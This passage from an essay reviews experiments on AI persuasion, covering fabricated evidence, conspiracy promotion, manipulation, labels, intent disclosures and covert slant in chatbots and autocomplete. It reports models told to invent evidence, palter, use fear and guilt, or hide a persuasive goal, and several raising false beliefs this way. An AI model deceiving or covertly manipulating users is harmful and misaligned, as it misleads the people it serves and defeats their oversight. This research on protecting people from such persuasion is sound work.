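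Linch accepts the results, but his lower estimate for AI in the real world covers a much broader set of abilities. He gives more weight to how little effect AI persuasion seems to have had in the real world than to a few rather artificial experiments. He also notes that experiments may understate what the models can do, since practical and ethical limits keep researchers from testing their full ability. Tadepalli calls the best systems superhuman "on paper" but finds no sign of superhuman persuasion in the real world.

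These writers disagree more about how much of persuasion the experiments cover than about the experiments themselves. Current AI does not meet the definition above, because researchers have shown that it clearly outperforms experts only in text, on policy opinions and very small donations. They have not shown the same lead in person, within an existing relationship, or where the listener has a lot to lose.

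The tie between the constrained AI and the coached debaters is consistent with the narrower claim, because speed is part of ability and no amount of training will let a human write 294 words in a second. But the tie suggests that the AI wasn't winning with arguments that no person could have thought of. A listener who asked it for one short point at a time, and spent a minute or two on each, might therefore face something closer to a very good human debater. The researchers imposed that pace on the AI, so they couldn't learn whether people would insist on it themselves.

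## Whether people can tell good arguments from bad ones

An AI that makes 37 claims in a short conversation is less of a threat if people can tell which are false. If Mercier is right about epistemic vigilance, true claims and sound arguments should persuade people much more than false and weak ones. Several large experiments bear on this, although most measured the accuracy of an AI's claims, which is only part of what makes an argument good.

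### Errors that people didn't notice

In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract the persuaders' factual claims and check them on the web. They also asked participants how much they felt their partner had "lied or made things up." Participants' answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

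Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with persuasion. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the total number of claims explained 89%. If people had been discounting the false claims, we would expect the number of accurate claims to predict persuasion better than the total.

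These are only correlations, because the researchers didn't instruct any persuader to lie. They compared conversations that happened to contain more or fewer errors. Some of the errors may have been minor, such as an outdated figure, which a listener could miss without being misled about anything important.

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues was much larger, with 76,977 UK participants in experiments covering 19 models and 707 political issues. Fact-checking rated 81% of the AI's claims as accurate, but the settings that made the AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. Telling a model to argue from information was the most persuasive of eight strategies. With that instruction, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% compared with 70% in one experiment, and 72% compared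 with 82% in another.

Other changes to the models had these effects:

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Using the newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Having open models send whichever reply a second model predicted would persuade best | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training open models on earlier successful conversations | No clear change | +4.9 |
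| Telling one open model to use fabricated information | No clear change | −2.5 |

The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would produce an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. The AI would make 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%. That implies about seven false claims per conversation instead of one, but also about sixteen true ones instead of five.

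Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the extra falsehoods merely accompanied the extra claims and didn't cause the extra persuasion. Telling a model to fabricate didn't make it more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction made the model only slightly less accurate. Once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims, they also found no sign that inaccurate ones made the model more persuasive. The falsehoods apparently didn't increase persuasion, but they didn't noticeably reduce it either, as they should have if listeners were catching them.

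### Out of conspiracy theories and into them

Conspiracy theories make a sharper test, because most of them are false, whereas both sides of a policy dispute can usually cite true facts.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation, lasting about eight minutes in all. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the AI, and all participants knew they were talking to an AI. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth and hadn't recovered two months later. In the original analysis, even people with minimal trust in AI lowered their belief by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale.

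*Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says that the researchers applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that problems with the public dataset made some published numbers hard to reproduce. The researchers say a reanalysis upholds the findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190 and still show a reduction of about 20%, lasting two months. In a further experiment with 1,297 people, described in *Just the facts*, the effect persisted despite most of the changes researchers made to the conversations.

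People in this experiment changed their minds when the AI was right, but that doesn't show they can tell good arguments from bad ones. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none as false. People who respond only to the truth would have changed their minds, and so would people who respond to anything that looks like evidence. To tell the two apart, researchers needed an AI that would also argue for conspiracy theories.

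*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers then randomly assigned people to an AI that argued for or against the theory. The instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. One participant began 49% sure that the government was spreading "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behavior. After GPT-4o supplied some fabricated evidence, the participant was 99% sure.

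| AI persuader | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims in its case for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

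Both versions of GPT-4o that were free to lie were about as good at talking people into theories as out of them. Grok and Gemini raised belief substantially even though more than 80% of their supporting claims were false.

People also did not think less of an AI that was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated its arguments stronger than those of the AI that argued against the theory, said it gave them more new information, and considered it no more biased. This may be partly because it agreed with something they already half believed.

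In the first experiment, true arguments did produce large changes in belief more often than false ones. Of the people who heard the case against a theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. Good evidence may occasionally settle a question when invented evidence can't. But people's starting belief averaged 55, so they had less room to rise than to fall, which may account for some of the gap.

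### An AI that has to tell the truth

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It remained about as good at talking people out of conspiracy theories, but its ability to talk people into them fell by almost two thirds.

Part of the drop came from the AI not following its instructions. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, it made no real attempt, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14 points. Even when the truthful AI did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as that of standard GPT-4o.

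This seems to conflict with the finding that accuracy hardly matters. Both results can hold if people can judge how well a set of facts would support a conclusion, but not whether the facts are true. An AI that is allowed to invent a leaked memo can make an excellent case for a cover-up, while one limited to true facts can offer only suggestive coincidences. The truthful AI's conversations contained almost as many relevant, checkable claims as before (12.0 on average, compared with 12.6), so its case was probably weaker rather than shorter. On most policy questions, a persuader has plenty of true facts to choose from, which may be why fabrication didn't make the AI more persuasive in the 2025 study.

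On this reading, Mercier is right that people respond to the strength of an argument, as did those who rejected AdviceAI's warning about sentient laptops. But this gives them little protection from a persuader who can make up the premises.

A rule against lying doesn't fully protect people either. Costello and colleagues found that belief in a conspiracy theory still rose in the quarter of conversations where the AI's case for it was most accurate, by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. They call this "paltering," or using true statements to mislead. For example, an AI could truthfully say that the US government once gave people drugs without their knowledge, and leave the listener to infer that it now sprays them from aircraft. Someone who checked the claim about drugs would find it true and might well trust the AI more.

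The fourth experiment tested GPT-5.2, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GPT-5.2 behaved as if it were under a truth rule, though it had not been given one. It was told to promote a theory and was free to invent evidence, but it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points. People who talked with the other three models under the same instructions became more convinced, so the GPT-5.2 participants were protected by the model they happened to get.

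### Correcting the record

To correct any misinformation, the researchers told participants after an AI had argued for a theory that it might have used false or fabricated information. Participants then talked with a second AI, which rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had been before either conversation. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the starting level. The participant who had become 99% sure of the chemtrails theory ended at 10%.

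Beliefs acquired this way can evidently be corrected easily, at least in the first few minutes. But the second AI had the full transcript of the first conversation, including the first AI's instructions, and it spoke to people before they had repeated the claims to anyone or acted on them. Someone misled at home would first have to suspect that something was wrong. The correction also came from an AI arguing a case, so accepting it doesn't show that people had become better at judging what AI tells them.

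### Fear, guilt and other pressure

Some bad arguments exploit people's fears and insecurities instead of misinforming them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which 233 people made hypothetical decisions about money and emotional problems. Those who talked with a manipulative AI were significantly more likely than those who talked with a neutral one to shift toward harmful options and away from the best one.

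But the participants lost nothing by choosing badly. And if the neutral AI wasn't promoting any option, the comparison can't show whether manipulation works better than honest persuasion.

Akbulut and colleagues came closer to testing that in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as getting someone to put more money into the riskier of two funds. They told one version to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. They gave the other version the same goal without any tactics and told it not to deceive anyone.

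In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Yet the two versions didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or got them to agree to sign a petition. Both did better than one-sided information cards. In the other two domains, the first version was more effective on some measures. It strengthened more people's existing preferences about investments and reversed more people's preferences between two health supplements.

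People were less likely to change their minds when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. This doesn't establish which tactics work, because the AI may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

The policy result is encouraging for Mercier's side, since more than tripling the rate of manipulative replies gave the AI no advantage that the researchers could detect. But a guilt trip is fairly easy to notice, unlike an invented statistic, which looks just like a real one.

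### How Mercier could reply

Mercier could object that these experiments were unfair to the participants, who had no way to check what they heard, little at stake, and no reason to expect researchers to lie to them.

The first point is a good one, since Akbulut and colleagues barred people from leaving the browser window, and the conspiracy conversations with GPT-4o typically lasted five or six minutes. The theory of epistemic vigilance also never implied that people can detect a falsehood that fits everything they know. A made-up figure for the cost of a housing plan wouldn't contradict anything Joan knew, so she would have no reason to question it. This largely explains why people's suspicions didn't track the AI's errors and why fabricated evidence worked. It is less reassuring about life outside the laboratory, where Joan had two weeks and checked three facts out of twenty. It also doesn't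 explain why paltering worked, because checking each claim would only have confirmed it.

The fourth conspiracy experiment provides some support for the second point, about stakes. Participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in favor of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for the theory, the proportion who would post in favor rose by less than 9 points, and chance could explain the increase for each model.

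People seem more careful when their reputation is involved, but this may only reflect a fear of looking foolish, since they still became more convinced in private. Voters, who choose in private, don't have that fear. Higher stakes don't always help either. In the quiz experiment, people earned money for correct answers, and Claude still steered them to wrong ones more often than human persuaders did.

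The third point is the hardest to dismiss. The consent form in the 2026 conspiracy experiments included a note that some information might not be accurate, but participants could easily forget it, and people have good reason to trust university researchers. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot an ordinary question may be just as unguarded. A person who suspected that a campaign was paying for the chatbot's answers would have reason to be more guarded, but hardly anyone in these experiments had such a reason.

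## Whether distrust of the source weakens persuasion

Other researchers have given people a reason for suspicion before an attempt to persuade them and measured how much less their opinions changed. These experiments are the most relevant to the dispute between the two positions, because only the second predicts that good reason to suspect the speaker's motives will make much difference.

### Oppenheimer, *Pravda* and the sleeper effect

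*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) describes an experiment with history students at Yale. The students read articles on four current topics, each with an author or publication named at the end. The researchers varied the names but kept the text the same. One article, on whether a practical atomic submarine could yet be built, was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students considered trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% considered trustworthy.

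The students learned about the same amount from trusted and distrusted sources, answering 84% and 82% of factual questions correctly, respectively. But the share of cases in which they moved toward the article's position exceeded the share in which they moved away by 23 percentage points with a trusted source and only 7 points with a distrusted one.

Four weeks later the gap had closed. The figure for trusted sources had fallen to 12 points, and the figure for distrusted ones had risen to 14. Psychologists call such a delayed rise a sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought the students still remembered the content but no longer connected it with the source.

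If this happened routinely, suspicion would protect people for only a few weeks. But the comparison rested on 61 students, and *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) calls the sleeper effect "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate." *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined the available experiments. Over time, the effect of distrusted sources grew by only 0.08 standard deviations, while that of trusted sources shrank by 0.21, so the gap narrows mainly because trusted sources lose influence.

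The delayed rise was larger when people learned about the source only after the message, so a notice probably works better at the start of a conversation than at the end. If Joan found out a week later that a campaign had run her chatbot, she would already have absorbed the twenty facts and might eventually rely on them again.

### Judging by the source or arguing back

Kumkale and Albarracín also describe an influential theory of when the source matters, the elaboration-likelihood model of Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. In this model, people judge a message by simple cues, such as the speaker's credibility, unless they are able and motivated to think hard about it. Then they respond to the quality of the arguments, whoever makes them. If the model were a complete account, distrust of the source would protect people least on the questions they care about most.

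Warnings seem to work differently. They give people persuasion knowledge, an awareness that someone is trying to persuade them and how. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright, who developed this idea in 1994, argued that people deal with a message differently once they recognize it as an attempt to persuade them.

*Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined experiments in which people learned that a message against their own views was coming. In 17 experiments, people who were warned ended up 0.38 standard deviations further from the message's position than people who received the message without a warning. In seven comparisons with people who received no message, the warned people still ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position, but the results varied so much that the true average could be zero.

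Warnings produced the most resistance on topics with immediate consequences for the listener. In one small experiment from 1979, a warning reduced persuasion by 1.3 standard deviations among people with a personal stake in the topic and by 0.2 among people without one. Wood and Quinn explain this by proposing that a warning leads people to argue back mentally, and that they do so more when the topic matters to them. On this account, distrust can protect people who are thinking hard by making them look for flaws.

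Looking for flaws takes attention, though. In three small experiments, researchers distracted people between the warning and the message, and the warning then produced no resistance. This fits poorly with Mercier's view that distracted people are harder to persuade. It also suggests that a warning might be less effective against an AI that answers instantly and at length, because people would have little time to think of objections.

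A warning can backfire before the persuader has said anything. When researchers measured opinions between the warning and the message, people had already moved 0.37 standard deviations toward the position they expected to hear, and further if they expected to hear it from an expert. Wood and Quinn suspect that people give in early so that they won't feel gullible later. These shifts were shallow, and people went back to their old opinions if the researchers canceled the message. Still, telling the public that AI persuasion is irresistible may not be a good way to protect them from it.

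### Learning that the source is a machine

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes mixed results from early experiments on AI labels. In some, people judged arguments less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them, while in others this belief made little difference. But people's ratings of how persuasive a message is don't reliably show how much it changes their views.

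Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, measured how much a message changed people's views. They had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies on which few people have firm views, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label attributing the message to an expert AI model, some saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label.

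Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. People who saw the AI label moved 0.1 points more than people who saw no label, and the true difference is unlikely to exceed 2 points in either direction. They moved 1 point less than people who saw the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Older people, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

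This is a good test of whether people discount a message merely because an AI wrote it. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought the author was an AI, so the label gave most people new information, and nearly everyone who saw it believed it.

The same seems to be true of conversations. The conspiracy study that Waldron described is Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. All 955 participants talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held, but some expected to talk with an AI and others with an "expert." Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, with no detectable difference between those groups. In the "expert" group, 45% wrote comments showing they thought their partner was human, while 21% suspected an AI.

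A more recent experiment found the opposite. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 argued against COVID-19 conspiracy theories with people who disliked the vaccine. Belief fell by 7 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants considered the AI less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom to decide. The researchers had predicted that the AI label would be more persuasive, because people might feel less judged by a machine.

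The difference may be smaller than it looks. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. The roughly 180 who remained in that group were probably less suspicious. If the excluded 87 hadn't changed their minds at all, including them would have lowered the group's average to about 9 points.

Other evidence also suggests that health is a special case. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review from October 2026, describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an AI label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. People may care more about the source when their own health is at stake. Outside health, I see little sign that knowing the source is a machine makes people harder to persuade.

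### Learning what the machine has been told to do

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared an identity label with a disclosure of intent. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot based on GPT-5.6. The researchers chose policies on which AI had been especially persuasive in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, and reused that study's most effective instructions, which told the chatbot to argue from facts and evidence and not to reveal its goal. All participants knew that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

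About a third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge and a statement that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat. The rest saw a card with the same badge and statement, plus four further pieces of information:

- the chatbot's goal was to change their opinion, and the position it would argue for was the one shown;
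- it had instructions not to reveal this goal during the conversation;
- part of those instructions, word for word;
- it would use facts, evidence, data and expert opinions to persuade them.

Their banner described the chatbot as "instructed to change your opinion."

People who saw no notice moved 12.6 points toward the chatbot's position, compared with 13.1 points for those who saw the identity label and 6.3 for those who saw the intent disclosure. These figures compare opinions before and after the conversation, with no neutral conversation as a baseline, but the differences between groups are reliable because people were randomly assigned. After adjusting for starting opinions, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points, with a plausible range of 4.4 to 9.2. The label's effect was close to zero and very probably smaller than about 2 points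 in either direction.

The label failed at least partly because it gave people no new information. In every group, 98% or 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the people who saw no notice remembered seeing an AI label. Because nearly everyone knew they were talking to a machine, this experiment provides little evidence about whether people discount what machines say. Gallegos and colleagues provide better evidence.

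The intent disclosure did give people new information, and they seem to have used it to argue back. They reported looking for flaws and thinking of counterarguments more than the other groups did. In the chat, 15.5% openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with about 7% in each of the other groups. They also wrote slightly more messages and stayed longer, so giving up on the conversation doesn't explain the chatbot's loss of influence. They found the conversation more manipulative but were not noticeably angrier.

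It is less clear which part of the disclosure worked. Knowing the chatbot's goal may have been enough, or people may have reacted to the order to hide that goal, which makes a campaign look dishonest. Participants who saw the disclosure did consider the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties for it. Some may also have reported smaller changes of mind than they felt, because people dislike admitting that a chatbot persuaded them after a warning that it would try. A second survey some weeks later that didn't mention the chatbot would help determine whether they had underreported.

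Only 79% of those who saw the disclosure remembered it correctly at the end. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among people who noticed and remembered it. The chatbot would still have shifted these people's views by several points, even though they knew exactly what it was meant to do.

### A general warning

An intent disclosure works only if the campaign reveals its own instructions. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that doesn't require the campaign's cooperation. Participants read that language models can sound confident but aren't always accurate or balanced, that the models may have "motives beyond just providing accurate information," and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The warning didn't mention the chatbot participants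 were about to use.

In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy in the first experiment, and Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions in the second. The 48% figure includes a version of the warning in the second experiment that also revealed which side the chatbot would take. The general warning alone reduced the change by 46%, and adding the chatbot's side made no detectable difference, though the experiment was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

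The figure of about half is an average of percentage reductions across topics and styles of argument. In absolute terms, the warnings reduced the change by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. People without a warning moved 8.4 points on average, so dividing one by the other gives a reduction of only about a quarter. The two averages probably give different weight to the two experiments.

However, the chatbot didn't cause all of the 8.4 points of movement. It almost always argued against people's initial opinions, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. A warning couldn't prevent that part, so the warning probably reduced actual persuasion by more than a quarter.

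The warning didn't significantly lower people's general trust in AI. At most, it seems to have lowered it by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale. People can evidently become more careful in a political conversation without deciding that AI is unreliable in general. But the warning mentioned both honest mistakes and hidden motives, so we can't tell from the experiments whether it worked by making people doubt the AI's competence, suspect its intent, or both.

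### When suspicion keeps out the truth

Distrust can also make a chatbot less persuasive when it is right. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had GPT-4.1 correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. They told the model to stay truthful and argue for the view that most academic economists share. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward sources friendly to the party they opposed. In the strongest version of this warning, they also saw a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

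Without any such message, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest message it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The share of firm believers who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. As in the intent experiment, suspicious people wrote and argued more, but this time they were resisting a correction that most economists would endorse. The message also lowered their trust in AI chatbots generally.

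Scott Alexander's policy of ignoring arguments that sound too good has the same drawback. None of these experiments shows that a warning makes people better at telling true claims from false ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated that the intent disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 policies, and the chatbot is unlikely to have had a poor case on every one. Their method pulls the estimates for individual policies toward the average, though, which makes the effects look more alike than they are. An experiment could test whether a warning improves people's judgment by giving the same warning to people talking to an honest chatbot and people talking to a lying one. If the warning made both chatbots equally less persuasive, it would protect people from lies only by making them harder to persuade of anything, true or false.

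### People who already distrust AI

Orchinik and Rand note that people who distrusted AI changed their views less after talking to it in studies by Costello and colleagues in 2024 and Lin and colleagues in 2025. These people were already skeptical without being warned, which seems to support the idea that distrust weakens persuasion but may not settle the question.

This evidence is weaker than that from the warning experiments, because the researchers didn't assign people to distrust AI. People who distrust AI may also have firmer opinions, know more about the topic, or dislike changing their minds for anyone. Hovland and Weiss raised this objection in 1951 about research on army films. Viewers who considered a film propaganda had changed their opinions less, but they might have been people who respond less to any mass media.

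Even if distrust does cause resistance, it leaves people far from immune. In the original analysis by Costello and colleagues, even people with minimal trust in AI became less sure of their conspiracy theories. General trust in AI may also be the wrong thing to measure. Orchinik and Rand's warnings cut persuasion substantially but had little effect on general trust, so the resistance must have come mostly from something narrower, such as suspicion of that particular conversation.

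### What European law requires

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of chatbots and other systems that interact directly with people to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment in the week before that date and modeled the identity label on this rule. Such a label seems to offer almost no protection against persuasion in a chatbot conversation.

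The rule also makes it harder for a chatbot to pass as a human being, which may matter in health conversations if Ballot and colleagues are right. And people may want to know what they are talking to, even if knowing doesn't change their minds. The experiment doesn't show whether labels help on social media, where readers often can't tell whether AI wrote a post, but the results of Gallegos and colleagues suggest that a label would do little to reduce persuasion there either.

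Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose building on another EU law, Regulation 2024/900, which requires political advertisements to name their sponsors. Advertisers that use personal data to target people must also explain the main criteria they use. The regulation doesn't cover chatbots, but a similar rule could require a campaign to disclose what it has instructed its chatbot to do. Campaigns would have a reason to resist, because the disclosure made people less inclined to agree and also lowered their opinion of the campaign.

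### How much protection, and for whom

The experiments used different topics, models and measures, so their results are only roughly comparable:

| Experiment | What people learned | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | An AI wrote the message | No detectable reduction |
| Boissin and colleagues | The partner was an AI, not an "expert" | No detectable reduction |
| Ballot and colleagues | The partner was an AI, not a human | Nearly halved, on COVID-19 |
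| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT was biased against their party | Reduced by 28% |
| Orchinik and Rand | Language models can be used to persuade | Reduced by about 46% |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | This chatbot had instructions to persuade them | Reduced by about half |

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to refuse an AI's authority. But if people commonly discounted claims just because a machine made them, labeling claims as AI-made should have made them less persuasive, and outside health it didn't. There is much better evidence that suspicion of intent weakens persuasion. Text that raised this suspicion removed between a quarter and a half of the effect, which is a large reduction for something people read in under a minute.

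The remaining effect can still change what someone does. Suppose two voters each shift by the average amounts in the intent experiment. A voter who starts at 40 on the 100-point scale would end up in favor of the policy, at about 53, without the disclosure, but would stay opposed, at about 46, with it. A voter who starts at 46 would end up in favor either way.

These figures come from people who saw a single notice just before or during a single conversation. The effect may fade as notices become familiar, and people may learn to click past them as they do with cookie banners. It could also be larger outside the laboratory, because some people would close the window on seeing that a chatbot was meant to change their opinion. In the intent experiment, participants had to stay for at least two rounds to finish the study.

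A disclosure also works only if the operator is honest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and auditable, but a foreign government or a fraudster would ignore the rule or describe a persuasive chatbot as neutral. If people came to rely on disclosures, a chatbot without one might seem safer than it was.

General warnings avoid this problem, because a school or an election authority can issue them without the persuader's help. But Orchinik and Rand's participants read their warning just before chatting. Someone who heard the same warning in a classroom a year earlier might not think of it while asking a chatbot about a housing plan. The warning also wouldn't help people like Joan's sister, who hear the chatbot's case only secondhand.

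## Influence that people do not notice or do not recognize as persuasion

The warnings in those experiments gave people a reason to look for flaws in what a chatbot would tell them. People can't prepare that way for influence they don't know about. Joan asked a chatbot about two candidates, so she at least knew she was making up her mind. She would probably be less alert to a slant in the advice of an assistant that plans her meals, the phrases her email program suggests, or the posts of a friendly stranger on a forum who is really an AI.

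### A slant in an everyday assistant

Whoever controls an assistant's hidden instructions can tell it to favor one side, and users see only the replies. *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) describes how Jillian Fisher and her colleagues tested this on 299 American Democrats and Republicans. Some participants talked with a neutral chatbot. For the others, the researchers secretly added an instruction to every message, such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat."

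The first task was about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, on which few people have firm views. After a short conversation with a slanted chatbot, people tended to move toward its side. In the second, they played a mayor dividing a city's budget. Republicans who discussed their plan with the liberal chatbot gave more to education and welfare and less to public safety. The slanted chatbots used no more rhetorical techniques than the neutral one, but they focused on different topics, the conservative one on security and veterans and the liberal one on fairness.

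About half the people with a slanted chatbot noticed the slant when asked afterwards, and their views had shifted just as much as those of people who didn't notice. This suggests that noticing a bias offers little protection, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to notice. The people whom the chatbot pushed hardest may have been the most likely to notice, which would hide any benefit of noticing.

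*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models explicitly instructed to argue for a position with models that simply gave information, including whatever slant they had from training. The instructed models moved people toward the position. The others had no detectable effect, and the researchers could rule out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance would matter.

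In all these experiments, people had to discuss a topic the researchers chose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) let users choose what to discuss. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a custom-built chatbot that argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally, without admitting what it was doing. The second had an unmodified chatbot. The third had the unmodified chatbot and then a single, openly persuasive conversation.

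Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The small average effect may mean that the chatbot's hidden arguments were weak, that it rarely had a chance to make them, or both. If Joan uses such an assistant every day for recipes and letters but mentions the economic policy only once in two months, or never, it has little chance to change her mind about the policy.

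If every user had raised the policy, the hidden arguments would have moved them by an average of only 0.034 standard deviations, which would mean that hiding an argument makes it weak. If only one user in ten had raised it and nobody else had changed, those who raised it would have moved by an average of 0.34 standard deviations, almost as much as people did in the open conversation. That would mean hidden arguments work about as well as open ones but seldom occur. The open conversation also came last, so its effect had less time to fade.

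Either way, the result is reassuring about assistants that discuss a topic only when users raise it. An operator could have the assistant bring up the policy unprompted, but users who had asked about something unrelated might wonder why.

People may also be harder to influence on politics because they already have opinions about it. Research on other kinds of judgment has found that people can pick up small biases through repeated exposure. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, a 2024 study, shows that people who repeatedly interact with a biased AI become more biased themselves.

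### Suggestions while writing

Autocomplete is harder to recognize as persuasion because the person it influences is doing the writing. The program suggests an ending for her half-typed sentence, and she accepts it with a keystroke or keeps typing.

In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), people wrote film reviews with a program whose suggestions leaned positive or negative. Writers who already agreed with the slant didn't notice it, while those who disagreed generally did. One writer, asked about the negative suggestions, hadn't thought of bias and assumed "the system knew [the movie] was bad." That writer treated the program as an authority on films, so refusing to defer to it would have helped.

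Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) showed in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* that suggestions from an AI writing assistant can change people's opinions as well as their text. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. People who received suggestions favoring one answer leaned toward it in the post and in a survey afterwards.

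*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two further experiments that several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published in 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in schools. Some had autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favored the tests, some first read a list of the same arguments, and some had no help. On a five-point scale, the people with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the people without help. That would be around 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, although these opinions are not directly comparable with those in the debate experiments.

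The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. They had still seen the suggestions, and rejecting a phrase takes some thought about what it means. Autocomplete also moved people more than the list of arguments did, so the information in the suggestions can't explain the whole effect.

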